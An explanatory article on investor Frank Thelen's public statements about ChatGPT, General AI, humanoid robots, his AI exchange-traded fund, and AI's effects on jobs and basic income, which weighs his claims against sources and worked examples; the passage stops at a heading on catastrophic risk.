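# Frank Thelen on ChatGPT, generative AI and where AI is heading

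## Who Frank Thelen is and how he reacted to ChatGPT

Frank Thelen (born 1975) is a German technology investor, author and television personality based in Bonn. He became famous through *Die Höhle der Löwen*, the German version of the American *Shark Tank*, in which founders pitch their businesses to a panel of investors. Since 2023 he has also talked about artificial intelligence (AI) at conferences, in podcasts and on LinkedIn, mostly to people outside the field. He dropped out of a computer science degree to start a company. He built software for a living and now invests in other people's, but he is not an AI researcher.

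That first company, Softer Solutions Media, dates from 1994 and made a platform for producing multimedia CD-ROMs. After a merger it became Twisd AG, which sold a router for connecting local networks to the internet, prepared to go public in 1999 and went bankrupt when the dot-com bubble burst. Thelen co-founded the online photo service ip.labs in 2004, and Fujifilm bought it in 2008 for an estimated 13 to 19 million euros. In 2011 he started doo, a document management app, which failed in its original form and came back in 2014 as the scanner app Scanbot. The American software company Apryse bought that business in July 2025. According to Freigeist's *Frank Thelen*, a short profile on his venture firm's website, he has founded and managed over ten companies.

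Thelen has led Freigeist Capital (called e42 until 2017) since 2014. It buys stakes in young companies such as the satellite maker EnduroSat. He sat on the television panel from 2014 to 2020 and returned to it in autumn 2025. Between 2018 and 2021, he and Dorothee Bär, then minister of state for digital affairs, led the federal government's Innovation Council on digitalisation, an advisory body that met twice a year.

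In 2021 he founded a second firm, 10xDNA Capital Partners, whose funds buy shares in listed technology companies and are open to ordinary savers. The firm has been called TEQ Capital since July 2024, and it added an exchange-traded fund for AI in January 2026. Thelen therefore earns money when the public believes in technology shares. This is no reason to dismiss what he says about AI, but much of it appears in material that also advertises his funds.

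### Four terms

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request. Older commercial AI mostly sorted and scored existing items, such as by flagging suspicious payments or ranking search results. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, made generative AI available to anyone with a browser.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). During training, a program compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. To answer a question, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". No step checks whether a sentence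 is true, so a fluent answer can be wrong.

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Typically, a language model proposes a step, a program executes it, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. In a 2026 LinkedIn post, which is labelled "Ad" and appears in his *Newsroom*, Thelen likewise writes that chatbots answer questions, while agents "take over workflows". His example is the agent that prepares him for pitch meetings by analysing the company, scanning the news, checking the numbers and drafting three critical questions.

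Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Some definitions require it to perform as well as an average adult and others as well as the best experts, so two people who name the same year for its arrival may be predicting different things. Thelen and his fund company prefer the term General AI.

### "10xDNA" and exponential growth

Thelen set out his general view of technology before ChatGPT existed, in *10xDNA: Das Mindset der Zukunft* ("The mindset of the future"). The book came out in May 2020 and reached number four on the *Spiegel* bestseller list within two weeks. It covers AI, quantum computing and other technologies, and argues that they improve exponentially and that Europeans, including Germans, will fall behind America and China unless they adopt what Thelen calls a "10x mindset". The name refers to tenfold improvement,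 where an established company would plan for a few percent.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, while linear growth adds the same amount. If two machines both start with a performance of 1, and the first gains 1 every year while the second doubles, both reach 2 after one year. After three years the first is at 4 and the second at 8, after five years they are at 6 and 32, and after ten years at 11 and 1,024. Thelen said that change "starts slowly, but then it will grow rapidly" in *Disruptive Innovation in Europe with Frank Thelen*, an episode of *FYI - For Your Innovation*, the podcast of the American fund manager ARK Invest. The episode is undated but comes from the years when his company was still called 10xDNA. He was talking about cars and his fear that Germany could soon lose that industry to Tesla, in which he and ARK both held shares.

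Exponential growth can be fast or slow, depending on the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years, so a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. That is a little over three years if T is one year, and almost seventeen if T is five. *Technologiejahr 2024* (2024), a set of marketing slides from Thelen's company 10xDNA, describes the world's data volume as growing exponentially at 23 percent a year. At that rate, the volume doubles roughly every three years and four months and grows tenfold in eleven years. This is still fast for a whole industry, but slow enough to leave time to adapt.

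How long the growth can last depends on what is being measured. ChatGPT spread about as fast as any consumer technology in history. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, cites OpenAI's figure of 700 million weekly users by July 2025, less than three years after the release. Four more doublings would make 11 billion users, more than the world's population, so user growth has to level off soon. The models' capabilities have no such obvious limit, and we can infer little about them from the number of users, or the reverse.

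According to the same slides, 10xDNA's first fund, which Thelen launched in September 2021 to invest in disruptive technologies, had lost 39.8 percent by the end of 2023, even after gaining 33.3 percent that year. These figures imply a loss of around 55 percent by the end of 2022. The fund only climbed back above its issue price by mid-2026. Thelen may have been right about the direction of the technology throughout, but share prices had run ahead of it in 2021.

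The part of Thelen's argument about Europe holds up better, though not completely. In the *FYI* episode he attributed Europe's lag to German caution and a lack of money for companies that have outgrown their first round of funding. ChatGPT's reception in Germany partly supports the point about caution. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Three years of ChatGPT* found that it spread rapidly in private life, mainly among younger people, while companies were more hesitant. But the foundation traces the hesitation partly to features of the product, such as its transparency, and recommends that Europe build or adapt models that suit institutions better instead of copying ChatGPT late. If that is right, a bolder mindset would not be enough, because a company can have sound reasons to wait for a tool it can check.

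### What he said in 2023 and 2024

A German speakers' agency published a portrait of Thelen on 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT came out. *Frank Thelen* (Schlangenotto, 2022) described his fund as investing in several future topics, "such as blockchain or artificial intelligence".

There is little record of Thelen's first reaction to ChatGPT. His earliest dated remark on AI found so far is from May 2023, almost six months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. In *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 after year of training on Azure supercomputer*, Crouse (2023) reported that the model reasoned better and was available to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with a waiting list for developers. No comment by Thelen on that launch has been found.

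The May remark comes from OMR, a large digital marketing conference in Hamburg where AI was the main topic that year. Weinand (2023), in *Frank Thelen at OMR in Hamburg on the future of technology*, summarised his talk on 15 May for the same speakers' agency. Thelen told the audience that AI would fundamentally change the world, and called for using it to make better decisions and solve complex problems. He said the threat to your job is not AI but "a human that can handle AI". The rest of the talk was about start-ups and Germany's need to invest in education and research. Thelen's agenda was the same as in the 2020 book, but with AI given first place. Weinand's heading for the AI passage mentions opportunities and risks, but the only risk in the passage is to people who fail to learn the tools.

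He was more specific two months later, when he spoke to investors and founders on the Most Awesome Founder Podcast, from the German business school WHU. The episode, *The impact of AI on Startups, VC and Society with Frank Thelen* (2023), appeared on 19 July. According to the hosts' summary, Thelen complained that many start-ups were just putting an "AI startup" label on their pitch decks without any breakthrough behind it. He thought real advances took deep research and teams prepared to suffer for years before they had a product that customers wanted. He also thought software could help investors like him sort the many companies that approach them, but that judging founders and markets still needed people. The summary adds "(yet!)" here, which may be his comment or the hosts'. They also asked him about the European Union's plans to regulate AI and about automating venture capital from end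 to end, but the episode notes list only the questions.

The January 2024 slides apply the same distinction to the stock market. 10xDNA credited the "generative AI wave" with helping to lift American share indices in 2023, but noted that few companies had gained from it. The S&P 500 rose 23 percent, its seven largest technology companies 78 percent, and the rest 11 percent. For 2024, the firm expected a clearer separation between hype and substance. Some companies, it wrote, were already using generative AI as a competitive advantage, while others played "Buzzword-Bingo", also a chapter title in the July podcast. Its example of substance was Oscar Health, an American digital health insurer in its portfolio, which used generative AI to process claims and tailor messages to customers based on their health. 10xDNA planned to judge the company by whether it made its first adjusted profit in 2024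 and kept medical costs to no more than 82 percent of premiums.

This is the most useful part of the early material because an outsider can check it. An insurer that says it uses AI should eventually have lower costs than before, but lower costs would not show that AI had caused them, and the slides list pricing as well as efficiency as a source of the savings. The firm's market forecast needs more caution because it expected smaller companies to catch up with the big seven in 2024, and the firm's funds mainly offered investors smaller companies.

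The slides also show how the firm planned to use AI in-house. It was developing software that would draw on news, financial data and filings with the American stock market regulator to screen and monitor companies and produce a first analysis for the research team. The firm called the combination of software and staff a "hybrid analyst", which matches what Thelen had said in July about machines sorting and people judging. The plan somewhat weakens the claim in his 2026 advertisement for his pitch-meeting agent that such preparation was "unthinkable" a year earlier, since his own company had announced much of it two years before the advertisement. If the advertisement is accurate, the change by 2026 was that the software did the work from start to finish without a person guiding each step.

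The two summaries and the slides do not mention ChatGPT or GPT-4 by name, so for these two years they show only how Thelen reacted to generative AI in general. He was enthusiastic on stage and warned investors about empty labels. He may well have said more in his German-language podcast, *Innovation Pulse*. Podstatus' *Innovation Pulse* (2025) lists 96 episodes up to July 2025.

### The sources and their limits

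Long interviews are the best evidence of what Thelen thinks, since a host can ask him for reasons. His LinkedIn posts are also his own words, but they are a few sentences long and usually state a conclusion without his reasoning. Some, like the one on agents, are paid advertising.

Summaries by other people need more care. Weinand wrote for an agency that arranges Thelen's talks, and the article ends with an invitation to book him. Its one quotation is in English although the conference was in Hamburg, so the wording is probably a translation. The podcast hosts had no commercial tie of this kind, but they were advertising an episode and picked lines that would attract listeners. 10xDNA states in its slides that the fund documents are advertising and do not meet the legal standard of impartiality for financial analysis.

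Much of the material from 2025 and 2026 comes from Thelen's press office, which collects media reports and summarises them in a few lines. *Die nächsten fünf Jahre werden verrückter, als wir denken* (2026) ("The next five years will be crazier than we think"), a typical example, condenses a report by the Austrian site News.at on a speech Thelen gave at a congress in Zurich, so the speech was edited twice before it reached the reader. The office also decides what to include. Its index, *Press & articles*, leans towards television ratings, successful sales and fund gains. It lists an interview in the financial daily *Börsen-Zeitung* under the headline "Wir haben die harte Realität der Börse kennengelernt" ("We got to know the harsh reality of the stock market"), but the two-line summary ends with the fund's much better results since. No headline in the index mentions ChatGPT, and those about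 AI appear to date from late 2025 onwards.

Speaker profiles are the weakest sources, because nobody seems to update them. Bits & Pretzels' *Frank Thelen*, from a founders' festival in Munich, calls his company TEQ Capital, the name it took in July 2024, but still presents him as a leading member of the Innovation Council, whose work ended in 2021.

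## What he means by "General AI" and how soon he expects it

Thelen's preferred term is "General AI". Its fullest definition is in a notice from Deutsche Börse (2026), the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, published when TEQ Capital's first exchange-traded fund began trading in January 2026. According to the notice, General AI "can apply knowledge flexibly across a wide range of intellectual tasks", at human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one kind of task, such as playing chess, though it may do that task better than any person.

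The investment magazine Das Investment defined the term differently in July 2026. In an extract on Thelen's website, *General AI von morgen* (2026) ("The General AI of tomorrow"), General AI has general cognitive abilities like a person's and can apply its knowledge to new problems without special programming. This definition is about learning and sets no level of performance. A system that learned as flexibly as a below-average schoolchild might meet it, but would not meet the exchange's definition.

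Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a stricter standard: AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Suppose a system keeps accounts, writes software and translates contracts as well as trained professionals, but cannot look at a photo of a half-built shelf and work out which screw goes in next. It is General AI as Deutsche Börse defines it, because it applies knowledge across a wide range of tasks at human level, but it is not AGI in Hassabis's sense, because people can work out which screw to use. Hassabis has also proposed a much harder test, which almost every human would fail. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

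The best language models of late 2026 arguably already count as General AI under the wording of the exchange's notice, which leaves open how many tasks make a "wide range" and which humans set the "human level". Until someone defines both, a forecast that General AI is coming cannot turn out wrong. As far as is known, Thelen has not named a year for it.

The July extract also contains his largest claim, that General AI is humanity's greatest invention. The sentence is a paraphrase in the introduction to an article about his fund, and no interview or post is known in which Thelen puts it that way himself. The extract gives no reasoning for the claim. Thelen may have in mind something like the classic argument for it, made by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also take over the inventing. A January notice from his press office,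 *Frank Thelen startet ersten ETF* (2026) ("Frank Thelen launches first ETF"), says more modestly that he regards AI as the defining technology of the coming decades.

### Robots and the next five years

Thelen's most concrete forecasts are about humanoid robots, which he discussed on the German podcast *ungeskriptet* ("unscripted") in February 2026. According to his press office's summary, *Podcast „ungeskriptet“* (2026), he argued that these robots are fully developed now, not ten years away, and that companies only have to scale up production. He also said, according to the same summary, that AI could already take over much of classic office work.

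The claim about robots describes the present, so it can be checked now. If development is finished, a robot sold in 2026 should be able to do useful work for a whole shift, in a building its makers have never seen, without a person steering it remotely. Sales figures alone would not settle this, because research laboratories and event organisers also buy robots. A video would not settle it either, unless it was clear that nobody was operating the robot remotely. The claim would be wrong if most robots still needed remote operators, or if makers had to redesign hands, batteries or control software before ordinary customers could use them. The summary does not include the name of a robot or manufacturer, or a number of units.

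There are general reasons to doubt that only production is left. A body can be ready for the factory long before the software that controls it. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how much force a hand needs to plug in a cable. Reliability is also a problem. A robot that gets each movement right 99 percent of the time will complete a job of 100 movements without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). That is good enough for a demonstration, which the company can film again, but less acceptable to a customer who has to send someone to deal with the failures.

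Two months later, at the Zurich congress, Thelen predicted that humanoid robots would become "das größte Produkt der Welt" (the largest product in the world). *Die nächsten fünf Jahre werden verrückter, als wir denken* adds that several companies were about to start series production. This fits the February claim, but it also means that the scaling had barely begun. Thelen set no deadline, and "largest" could refer to units or revenue. To lead in units, robots would have to outsell smartphones, which sell well over a billion a year. Leading in revenue would be easier. If carmakers sell 90 million cars a year at an average of 30,000 euros and a robot costs 20,000 euros, robot makers would match carmakers' revenue at 135 million robots a year. Starting from 100,000 a year, sales would have to more than quadruple every year to reach that level in five years. If they doubled every year, it would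 take a little over ten. So if Thelen meant the next five years, the forecast could be badly wrong even if it eventually comes true.

He also has money in robotics. According to his *Newsroom* page, Freigeist was among the first investors in RobCo, a Munich robotics company now valued at over a billion dollars. His exchange-traded fund holds shares in Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot.

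The title of the Zurich notice quotes Thelen's prediction that the next five years will be "crazier than we think". The prediction does have a time limit, April 2031, but nobody can check it because it depends on what "we" were thinking in 2026. Thelen could make it testable by naming one thing he expects by then that most people don't. His examples from Zurich, the robots and technologies already taking shape in AI laboratories, are too general to test.

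Two founders of such a laboratory have been more specific. Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years when The Free Press Journal reported on him in October 2026, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. In November, Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, as Digg (2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses "minimal" to mean, roughly, that the system can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can typically do. Both dates fall well inside Thelen's five years, so his forecast is milder than theirs, and much harder to check. Anyone can check Legg's on 1 January 2028, although one miss would not refute him, because events with a probability of 65 percent fail to happen about one time in three. Hassabis and Legg also have a stake in the subject,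 since their employer sells AI.

The evidence from inside DeepMind is mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Steady progress could be enough for a very unusual five years, but it gives less support to the idea that every year must bring more change than the one before.

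### The TEQ General Artificial Intelligence ETF

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange throughout the day. Most ETFs copy an index, which is a list of companies with a weight for each. TEQ's index contains up to 100 companies from five categories: AI developers and cloud providers, AI chips, AI manufacturing, computing infrastructure, and data platforms together with IT security. Deutsche Börse's notice describes them as companies that contribute significantly to developing, using or selling General AI. The fund buys shares from this list but may leave some companies out or weight them a little differently, according to Baader Trading's *TEQ*, a trading page for the ETF.

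The fund is passive in that nobody picks its shares day by day. But TEQ had the index made specially, and it contains the companies that Thelen's team expects to profit from AI, so the index already reflects his firm's judgement.

The *Factsheet* (2026) from Hauck & Aufhäuser, which manages the fund, lists the holdings as of 19 January. About 35 percent of the fund was in semiconductor companies and their suppliers. The largest positions were Samsung (4.2 percent), Alphabet and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML (about 3.7 percent each). The July extract promises investors a share in General AI "abseits der Tech-Riesen" (away from the tech giants), which fits poorly with having Samsung, Alphabet and Amazon near the top, although none of them has a large weight. American companies made up 67 percent of the fund and German ones 2.3 percent, so in this respect Thelen invests in line with what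 he says about Europe's lag.

Thelen said he had privately invested one million euros in the ETF as seed money, according to the headline of an interview with the trade site Fundresearch, listed under *Press & articles* on his website. An ETF needs seed money because it has to own shares before customers can buy into it. The factsheet shows 40,000 fund shares in January, exactly one million euros' worth at the issue price of 25 euros, so the whole fund seems to have been Thelen's own money at that point.

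It has grown since but is still small. The table combines the factsheet with figures from Baader Trading and two data pages on the ETF, Stock Analysis' *TEQ* and Trackinsight's *TEQ*. Dividing the fund's size by its price gives the approximate number of shares, which helps show how much of the growth came from new money and how much from rising prices.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share (euros) | Fund size (millions) | Approximate number of shares | Source |
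|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | 25.50 | 1.02 | 40,000 | Hauck & Aufhäuser |
| 26 February | 25.42 | 3.02 | 119,000 | Baader Trading |
| 4 June | 35.94 | 14.07 | 391,000 | Stock Analysis |
| 27–28 October | 34.97 | 17 | 486,000 | Trackinsight |

More than half of the shares date from between late February and early June, when the price rose by about 40 percent. The price then slipped a little, and new money came in more slowly. Börse Stuttgart's *ETF Xtrackers Artific Intellig and BigDataUCITS ETF 1C* gives a volume of about 7.7 billion for a rival AI fund in June. But small AI funds are common, and justETF's *The best Artificial Intelligence (AI) ETFs* lists several in November that are no bigger than Thelen's. TEQ Capital as a whole manages more than 110 million euros, over a third of it from professional investors.

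Deutsche Börse puts the fund's annual cost at 0.69 percent, Trackinsight at 0.55 percent and Stock Analysis at 1.19 percent. The fees listed in the factsheet may explain the difference, because some are fixed and take a larger share of a smaller fund. The management fee is up to 0.55 percent a year, and distribution can add up to 0.20 percent. There are also fixed monthly charges of up to 2,500 euros for running the portfolio and at least 750 euros for custody. With the maximum portfolio charge and the minimum custody charge, the fixed charges come to 39,000 euros a year before tax, which is almost 4 percent of a fund of one million euros and 0.23 percent of a fund of 17 million. The much larger Xtrackers fund charges 0.35 percent.

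By late October the ETF had gained 36 percent since the start of the year, according to Trackinsight. AI shares then fell sharply. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent on 5 November alone. The October figure therefore probably makes the fund's performance look better than it was.

In August the business magazine Capital reviewed Thelen's ETF. His press office's version of the review, *KI-ETF von Frank Thelen* (2026), has the headline "Thelen schlägt den MSCI World" (Thelen beats the MSCI World, an index of large companies in developed countries). The ETF had gained about 34 percent and the MSCI World about 16. But the web address of Capital's article contains the words "kaum Zuflüsse von Anlegern" (hardly any inflows from investors), which was probably the magazine's own headline or close to it. The press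 office left this out of its headline and conceded only in the last sentence that there had been no great rush of customers.

The comparison with the MSCI World is also easy to win in a good year for AI, since it shows that AI shares did better than shares in general. Comparing the fund with other AI funds over the same months would show whether Thelen's team chose well. An earlier notice, *Besser als der Nasdaq 100* (2025) ("Better than the Nasdaq 100"), is about an unnamed new AI fund of his. It appeared on 6 November 2025, a week before the ETF's official launch and two months before its first price. If that fund is the ETF, the result can only come from applying the index to past prices, when everyone already knew which shares had gone up.

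### What the share price can and cannot confirm

A rising share price does not show that General AI is coming, because most of these companies do not need it. Samsung and ASML earn money when someone builds a data centre, whether the models inside end up matching people at everything or only at writing software. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30 percent chance of General AI by 2031. They think AI shares had an 80 percent chance of rising this year if it is on the way, and a 60 percent chance if it is not, because the building boom would have lifted them anyway. After seeing the shares rise by a third, they should raise their estimate only from 30 to about 36 percent (0.3 × 0.8, divided by 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6).

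Prices also move with buyers' mood, so they can change even if the likely arrival date of General AI does not. Deutsche Börse's market report of 21 April 2026 described a return of AI euphoria and strong demand for technology ETFs. By 28 July, traders told the exchange that investors were mostly selling these funds, amid doubts about what AI companies were worth.

Investors can also lose money when the technology does arrive, because they paid too much or bought the wrong companies. Thelen knows this from experience, since the internet kept growing after Twisd went bankrupt. When he launched his first fund in 2021, he said its value could triple in four to eight years (Voss, 2026, *DHDL-Investor Frank Thelen*, Börse Online). This is the clearest forecast he has made, with a number and a deadline. In September 2025, four years after the launch, the fund was below its issue price. To triple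 by September 2029 from its level in mid-2026, it would have to gain about 40 percent a year.

His firm responded sensibly to the losses. It hired experienced investment staff and now relies on discounted cash flow analysis, according to a December press office notice, *„Wir haben die harte Realität der Börse kennengelernt“* (2025). This method adds up the money a company should earn in future and counts later earnings for less. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, 100 euros earned in five years are worth 62 euros today, and 100 euros earned in ten years are worth only 39. An investor who is right about General AI but expects it five years too soon can therefore overpay by more than half.

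Thelen has two financial interests in the ETF. If he still holds his 40,000 shares, they were worth about 1.4 million euros in late October, a gain of 400,000, so he benefits when AI companies do well. This suggests he is sincere, since people seldom put a million euros into something they don't believe in. But he also has a reason to promote the theme whether or not he is right, because the fees depend on how much customers invest. The management fee on 17 million euros is at most 93,500 euros a year, and TEQ may not receive all of it. That is a modest sum, but it would grow if more savers bought the ETF after hearing that General AI is humanity's greatest invention.

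## What he expects for jobs, incomes and the economy

In February 2026, Thelen argued on the podcast *ungeskriptet* that AI could already take over "einen Großteil klassischer Büroarbeit" (a large part of classic office work), according to his press office's summary, *Podcast „ungeskriptet“*. The quoted words are the summary's paraphrase, and it does not define classic office work. The claim is about what AI can do and does not imply any particular number of lost jobs.

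Nine months earlier, at the OMR Festival in Hamburg, he had warned that companies and individuals who do not actively engage with AI risk being left behind. He thought many jobs could go "if there is no proactive engagement with AI". This wording is from *Sascha Lobo & Frank Thelen in the AI talk on the OMR stage* (2025), a summary by his speakers' agency, Premium Speakers, which contains no direct quotations.

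The podcast summary also raises the question of how people will earn a living if AI grows exponentially. It gives no answer, and the question may have been the host's.

These statements are less consistent than they seem. The warning in Hamburg implies that jobs are fairly safe if people engage with AI in time. But if software can do most of an office's work, the company that uses it most successfully may need the fewest staff.

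### The debate with Sascha Lobo

Thelen gave the Hamburg warning in a half-hour discussion with Sascha Lobo, a German author and commentator on digital life. *OMR25* (2025), the festival's page on the streaming service Joyn, gives the festival dates as 6 and 7 May. An AI system moderated the discussion, asking the questions, responding to the answers in real time and steering the conversation, which the agency calls a first on that stage. The agency does not name the system or say how well it handled the two men's disagreements.

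Lobo argued for a constructive and confident approach, and expected soft skills and the ability to manage AI-supported processes to become crucial. The summary doesn't include his reasoning, but there is a good case for this. When software drafts every letter, somebody still has to decide what the letter should achieve, catch mistakes such as the promise of a refund the company doesn't owe, and calm the customer if a mistake gets through. These parts of the job become more valuable as drafting gets easier. Lobo's position also gives employees something more definite to practise than the advice to engage with AI.

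The two men probably agreed more than the agency's contrast suggests, since both want people to learn to work with AI. Thelen himself had said in 2023 that judging founders still needed people. As far as is known, neither man estimated how many people would be needed to manage the processes that AI supports, and the effect on employment depends on that number.

Thelen's description of his own working day supports Lobo. In the LinkedIn post about the agent that prepares his pitch meetings, shown in his *Newsroom*, the software does the research and drafts three questions. Thelen still goes to the meeting and decides whether to invest, so the agent has taken over a task but not his job. If an analyst used to do the research, the analyst's job is the one at risk. The post carries the label "Ad" but names no advertiser, and it includes no figures for time saved or mistakes made, so it is weak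 evidence that such agents work well, even if Thelen uses one every day.

### Automating tasks and eliminating jobs

A job consists of several tasks, and an employer who automates some of them may end up with fewer staff, the same number or more. In a hypothetical office, ten people each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total. If AI takes over 60 percent of the work, 160 hours remain for people. Four people are enough if demand stays the same. If demand grows to 2.5 times its previous level, the office has 1,000 hours of work, of which AI does 600 and the same ten people do 400.

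In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the hours and demand grows by a factor *d*, the office needs (1 − *a*) × *d* times its former staff. It can keep everyone if demand grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). This factor is 2.5 at 60 percent automation, 5 at 80 percent and 10 at 90 percent, so each further step in automation requires a larger increase in demand.

Whether demand can grow that much depends on the product. Suppose wages are the office's only cost, the AI is free, and the office passes the whole saving on to its customers. Its price falls by 60 percent, and customers who buy 2.5 times as much spend the same as before (0.4 × 2.5 = 1). All ten people keep their jobs only if customers spend the entire saving on more of the same service. This could happen with software, because most companies have many programs they would like but can't afford. It is unlikely with tax returns, since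 most people need one a year at any price. Customers may spend the saving on something else, and then the new jobs appear in restaurants or care homes, where a former tax clerk may not want to work or may lack the training.

Checking also takes time. If people need 15 minutes to check each hour of work that the AI does, the office with unchanged demand has 220 hours of work left for people instead of 160, so it needs five or six of them instead of four.

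### The evidence from 2026

Some companies have tried to replace staff with AI and then changed course. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that AI would take on two out of three customer service tasks and replace 700 jobs. It is now hiring in customer service again, according to Reinboth (2026) in *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job* ("AI won't steal your job for now"). Reinboth describes a similar reversal in quality control at Ford, and says that IBM is creating entry-level jobs of a kind it had previously cut. These cases are evidence against the idea that a company can cut staff in proportion to the tasks it automates. But three companies are a small sample, and companies that cut jobs without needing to rehire have little reason to announce it.

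The heads of the AI companies disagree as well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI will automate half of all entry-level office jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he did not expect a jobs apocalypse of this kind.

Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects a gradual change. In *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) reports her view that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years and that a similar number may emerge. Germany has about 46 million people in work, so the losses would be less than 2 percent of all jobs, at a rate of around 53,000 a year. The disruption would mainly affect areas such as business services, banking and insurance, where much of the work is what Thelen seems to mean by classic office work.

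Thelen and Nahles can both be right, because software may be able to do a task years before companies reorganise around it. But anyone who concludes from his claim that most office jobs are about to disappear expects something very different from what Nahles does. Even if new jobs offset the lost ones, as she expects, there could still be a good deal of hardship, since a 55-year-old bank clerk does not automatically get one of the new jobs.

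Jobs could also disappear without layoffs if companies stop hiring. If the ten-person office needs only four people but dismisses nobody, and one in ten employees leaves each year, it takes almost nine years to shrink to four (10 × 0.9^8.7 ≈ 4). The statistics show no layoffs, but school leavers and graduates find that the office has stopped advertising jobs. Thelen's warning about people who ignore AI doesn't cover this group, because they may know the tools better than anyone in the office and still not be hired.

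### Universal basic income

Thelen supported a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone whether or not they work, before ChatGPT existed. By October 2020 he had written a guest column about it for the news site Focus Online, headlined "Das wahre Problem beim Grundeinkommen ist nicht das Geld" (The real problem with basic income is not the money). The web address contains the German for "basic income will come". Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be his. He is not known to have proposed an amount or a funding plan, and no known dated statement since ChatGPT's release shows him calling for a basic income by name.

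The labour economist Enzo Weber described in 2023 how fear of automation leads to this demand. If productivity rises while the number of jobs falls sharply, the economy produces more, but most people no longer receive a share of it through wages. At the Zurich congress in April 2026, Thelen said that rare earths, energy and chips would decide the economic game of the future, according to *Die nächsten fünf Jahre werden verrückter, als wir denken*. If he is right, the owners of mines, power stations and chip factories could receive a larger share of income, and people who live on wages a smaller one. He is not known to have drawn that conclusion himself.

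A full proposal would have to start with an amount. *Financing such an action would lead to major financial disruption in Germany*, a page from the business school WHU, uses 1,200 euros a month for each adult and roughly half that for each minor. With about 69 million adults and 14 million minors, the payments would come to around 1.1 trillion euros a year, roughly a quarter of Germany's economic output. The net cost would be lower, because the payment could replace some existing benefits and the state could tax it back from people with good incomes, but it would still be large enough to make money a real problem, contrary to what the headline of Thelen's column suggests. The page also lists possible benefits, including one that should appeal to a start-up investor, which is that people could take more risks, such as founding a business.

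Germany raises much of its public revenue from wages, through income tax and social contributions, and this revenue would shrink just as more people needed a basic income. The state would then have to rely more on taxing profits, property or consumption. A blog post from the University of Graz discusses a "robot tax" and an insurance scheme against lost income alongside a basic income. Insurance would be much cheaper because it pays only people who lose income, but somebody would have to decide whether a bookkeeper lost her job to AI or to a weak economy. It would also do little for graduates who had never had a job.

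Politicians in Germany have moved closer to Thelen's position. Mureithi reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who used to be cautious about basic income, now says it deserves serious consideration, and that digital minister Karsten Wildberger has suggested it could cushion the disruption. Mureithi also asks whether a basic income should only compensate people who lose their jobs or give everyone a share of the wealth that AI creates. Compensation could stop at what people need to live on, while a share of the gains would have to rise with them. Thelen's view on this is not known.

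### Whether personal initiative is enough

Thelen's advice is usually for individuals and companies. The preface to the 2021 edition of *10xDNA* (Thelen, 2021) addresses readers who want to use new technologies to their advantage in their private and working lives. The book has chapters on robots and automation, mobility, food and health, but none on work or incomes. According to the Belgian broadcaster BRF's summary of his message, everyone from farmers to dentists has to do something "damit wir nicht abgehängt werden" (so that we don't get left behind).

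This is sensible advice for one person. In the ten-person office with unchanged demand, the employee who uses AI best will probably keep one of the four remaining jobs. But if all ten follow the advice equally well, there are still only four jobs. Learning the tools can even speed up the cuts, because skilled users automate more.

Initiative helps the whole economy when it creates new demand, for example when one of the other six founds a company that sells something people could not afford before. This is the best argument for Thelen's approach, since he has spent his career founding companies and investing in them. History also supports it, since earlier machines destroyed many jobs but people found new work elsewhere.

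Fersen (2026) explains in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt* ("The work that won't come back") that automation pushes people out of old tasks, while new tasks appear that people do better than machines. The new tasks make up for the lost ones only until machines can do the new ones more cheaply as well. In 2020, for instance, Mercedes-Benz announced that its new Factory 56 was 25 percent more efficient than its previous S-Class assembly and would still employ more than 1,500 people. That is reassuring only as long as the factory has tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

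If General AI arrives as Thelen's fund company describes it, it could also do much of the office work in the companies that the six former employees might found. People would keep the tasks they can do more cheaply than AI, or where customers insist on a person, but nobody knows how many jobs that would leave or what they would pay. Savers could buy shares in AI companies, for instance through Thelen's ETF, but replacing an income of 30,000 euros at a return of 4 percent a year takes 750,000 euros, more than most people who depend on a wage will ever have to invest.

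## How he weighs opportunity against catastrophic risk

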